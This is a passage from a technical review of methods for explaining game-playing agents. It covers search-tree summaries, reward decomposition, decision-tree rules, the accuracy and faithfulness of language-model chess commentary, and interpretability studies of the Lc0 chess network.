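In two of the ten bottom-row wins after square 8, X's winning move also completes the left-hand column. In the table, square 7 leads to twice as many losses as square 8 because it doesn't block the middle column, which accounts for ten of those losses.

The method depends on someone choosing useful categories. Baier and Kaisers specify good and bad scenarios for each game in advance and leave automatic learning of these scenarios to future work. A plan that fits none of the categories doesn't appear in the explanation. They also note that two runs of the same search can build different trees and choose different moves, so an explanation may apply only to the run that produced it.

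Reward decomposition splits a value into named parts while the agent learns. If the reward is a sum of k parts, the agent can learn an action value for each part and add them up:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_k(s, a)

In a game like Pac-Man, the parts might be the points for ordinary pills and for power pills. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022 user study) found that such a breakdown helped people judge an agent's preferences in Pac-Man and in a highway-driving task. Adding summaries of the agent's behaviour generally didn't help, except in the driving task when the agent valued two types of reward almost equally. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) combines the breakdown with a view of what would have happened after a rejected action.

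Tic-tac-toe and chess have only one reward, at the end of the game. The expected reward is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, so it already has two parts. A designer who wants more parts has to divide the results further, as the table does with completed lines. The parts show what kind of win the agent predicts, but not what on the board led to that prediction.

Search programs also keep statistics that influence which move they choose. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) turn these into short texts, using a system that contains more than 1,400 games. In one Gomoku (five-in-a-row) position with 221 legal moves, the program played K12 and estimated its chance of winning at 54.91%, although 95 other moves had higher estimates and the best of them, M14, had 100%. According to the text, the program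 chose K12 because of a second statistic, which averages the results of simulated games that include a given move at any point, not just as the next move. M14 scored slightly worse than K12 on that measure.

The explanation leaves out how many simulations each estimate is based on. The program ran 4,671 simulations, 1,111 of them for K12, which leaves an average of about 16 for each of the other moves. M14's 100% may therefore come from only a handful of simulated games. The text also contradicts itself by describing the position as balanced while listing 89 moves as highly likely wins, although both statements come from the program's statistics.

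### Rules that a person can read

An agent can also score moves with patterns that people understand. *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2023) starts with policies that check each legal move against local patterns, such as "this move completes a line of five". Each pattern has a weight, and a softmax converts each move's total weight into a probability of playing it.

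These policies can have more than 800 patterns, and many of them overlap. In chess, for example, pawns move diagonally only when they capture, so a pattern for diagonal pawn moves and a pattern for pawn captures match the same moves. The weight of either pattern is hard to interpret without knowing the other's weight.

Soemers and colleagues therefore condense each policy into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a position and one candidate move. A tree limited to five questions per move contains at most 31 patterns. In tests across 43 games, trees with more readable output generally played worse. Trees that produced raw scores tended to be strongest, but a raw score is only meaningful when compared with the scores of the other moves. Trees that placed moves in the top quarter, middle half or bottom quarter were usually somewhat weaker, and simple chains of if-then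 rules were weaker still.

Small trees can still guide a search better than the full policy does, probably because they take less time to compute. Search guided by trees with at most three questions won an average of 70% of its games against plain search, compared with 58% for search guided by the full policy.

A readable rule may still be a poor guide to the game. In tic-tac-toe, Soemers and colleagues compared two trees with a single test each. One checked whether the move blocked a certain kind of two in a row, while the other in practice mostly picked out the centre square. In Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of the board, the first test in one tree checked for a pattern with no strategic purpose that the researchers knew of. An inspector would want to know about that pattern if the tree chooses the moves itself, because it is a real reason for the tree's play, but if the tree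 only imitates another program, the pattern may have played no part in that program's choices.

In *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming* (2025), Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues tried to explain an agent using only its recorded moves. They used genetic programming, which creates many small programs, changes and recombines them at random, and keeps the ones that score best. Each program checked a relation between squares, and a decision tree used the results to reproduce the agent's moves.

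In tic-tac-toe, the method reduced 1,000 programs to 21. Its explanation for one position amounts to "X has two pieces in the first column and the third square is free", which is a good reason to play there. In Connect Four, it kept 379 of 2,000 programs, and the tree became too large to understand. The training data contained only 439 moves, so the tree had almost as many programs as examples and may have largely memorised them.

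Eberhardinger and colleagues identify several causes. Their scoring rewarded programs for detecting common patterns, so many programs checked only one or two squares. The programming language also had no function for counting pieces and didn't include the rules of the game. These are faults of this method, so the result doesn't show that Connect Four has no readable explanation.

### Explanations in words

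Language models can explain moves in terms of plans and threats, but they often get the facts wrong. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) split chess commentary into small claims and checked them with an engine and other tools. One example comment describes a queen move to e4 as centralising the queen, attacking a bishop on b4 and preparing to advance along the e-file. Only the first claim is true, because the queen doesn't attack b4 and a pawn blocks the file.

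GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its checkable claims wrong without tools, and 9.2% wrong with an engine and tools for checking the board. But with or without the tools, it covered about 44% of the ideas that human experts had considered important. The best result for any model was about 58%. Looking up facts is therefore easier for these models than knowing which facts matter, although stronger models have appeared since the test. Hebbar and colleagues also show that fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. Under another evaluation method, a language model grading the commentary gave 4.9 out of 5 to a comment in which two of the three main claims were false.

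Even an accurate explanation may have little to do with how the model chose its move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, removed the names of moves from language models' explanations of endgame puzzles and asked a model to identify the move each explanation supported. GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own moves 38% to 40% of the time, but it might have picked many of the same moves from the board alone. Two other models recovered only 6% to 10%.

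A control test on 50 puzzles supports that doubt. Llama-3.3-70B recovered 4.7% of the moves from the board alone, 7.3% with the edited explanation and 68.0% when the explanation still named the move. It often failed to return a readable move, which especially lowers the first two figures. Most of the useful information was in the name of the move, not in the reasons for it. In pawn endings, explanations that used the expected chess terms made the model's move much easier to recover (55% of cases compared with 26%), but the move was correct only slightly more often (14% compared with 11%).

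QUEEN, the model that combines a language model with an Lc0 network, plays much better, but the lines of play in its explanations are less reliable than its moves. Bhaskar and colleagues found that its whole predicted line was free of mistakes in only 66.6% of ordinary positions. The sample explanation in their paper gives the best move before any reasons, so those reasons can't have influenced the choice.

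Giving a language model a search tree doesn't guarantee that its answers will be accurate. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) asked a model 21 questions about an agent crossing slippery ice. Fifteen answers mentioned all the evidence the researchers looked for, but this check didn't test whether the reasoning made sense. The paper's sample answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next.

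*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates the user's question into formal logic so that the evidence in the answer stays consistent with the search tree and the rules of the task. Lu and colleagues object that such systems need an expert to redesign the logic for each new task.

In Feng and colleagues' work on tic-tac-toe, a language model reads sample continuations, writes an evaluation of each candidate move and chooses a move by comparing the evaluations. Changing an evaluation could therefore change the move, which isn't true of a commentary added afterwards. However, the model doesn't compare the texts by a fixed rule, so a reader can't check its choice as they could check one based on scores.

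### Inside game-playing networks

Researchers can also study the network's computation directly. Probing trains a small classifier to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity, but a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses that information. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) found only a moderate correlation between how well a probe can read a concept and how important the concept is to the network. Activation patching replaces part of the network's internal activity with activity from an altered position and measures how the output changes.

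Diogo Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied both methods to Lc0's policy. The network contained information about moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, although the signal for the seventh was weak. It also appeared to consider more than one line. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another. The results varied greatly with the type of position, so they don't support a single description of how the network plans.

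*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows how this kind of analysis can help explain a mistake. In 8,648 chess puzzles, Lc0's policy favoured the right move in one of its middle layers but a different move in its final output. The network's look-ahead still worked in these positions, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and most of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. With the same change, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before.

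In 97.0% of the failed puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the policy's choice. A display of these values would therefore usually have revealed the mistake, but not whether the mistake was linked to a preference for safety. The evidence for that link is also limited, because the researchers measured safety with terms from an old version of Stockfish, tested the causes in only one network and did not identify how the network produces the preference.

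*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the activity of another Lc0 network into components that people can often label, such as "the opponent's knight", and traces how they affect the probability of a particular move. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the policy gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues attributed the checkmate's lower probability to components that gave too much weight to defensive concerns around White's g2 pawn, and supported this explanation by altering those components.

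The labels are only approximate. One component, labelled as detecting checkmate threats from the opponent's queen, was right 67% of the time when it was active, but it was active for only 10% of such threats.

All three studies examine how a network chooses moves rather than how it estimates results. The same methods could be used on a network that returns only a move, so such a network doesn't have to remain a black box. Anyone can read a table of outcomes during a game, but tracing a single decision requires access to the network and specialist work. Researchers could also use the methods on agents that predict outcomes, for example to investigate why the Oregon State network underrated an immediate win.

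### When there are too many moves to list

A chart can show 36 squares, and a table can hold the moves in a typical chess position, but many other tasks have far more options. In curling, a player can vary a stone's direction, speed and spin continuously, so there is no complete list of shots. Trying just 20 values of each would produce 8,000 rows. Soemers and colleagues also found that decision trees quickly become hard to understand when they have to distinguish between hundreds or thousands of moves, so their trees assess one move at a time.

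Some games also have no natural win, loss or draw. In an open-ended city-building game, a designer could define success as avoiding bankruptcy for ten years and display the chance of achieving it. But the display would explain the agent's choices only if the agent was pursuing that goal.

A player who wants advice may lose little by seeing a ranked shortlist or a few groups instead of every move. QUEEN, for example, gives three promising moves, and the Gomoku explanation sorts 221 moves into five groups. Someone looking for the agent's mistakes may lose more, because a top-five list leaves out a winning move that the agent wrongly ranks sixth.

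Leaving moves out of an explanation can also make it ambiguous. In the sample answer from Lu and colleagues, the agent could move in more than three directions, but the explanation covers only three. They point out that the user can't tell whether a missing action was unavailable, barely explored or simply left out.

Groups based on rank can make a losing move look good, because in a lost position even the moves in the top quarter lose. Groups can also be too broad to help someone choose between moves. In Hex, one of the trees that Soemers and colleagues examined gives a move a 98% probability of being in the middle half if it matches the tree's only pattern and 93% if it doesn't.

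Baier and Kaisers let users ask "why not" about any move, which reduces the drawback of showing only a short list. But users have to think of the move first, and the search may have barely examined it. In that case, Lu and colleagues' system can search the move further before it answers. This gives a better estimate, but one the agent didn't have when it chose its move. A faithful explanation would have to show both the original estimate and the new one.
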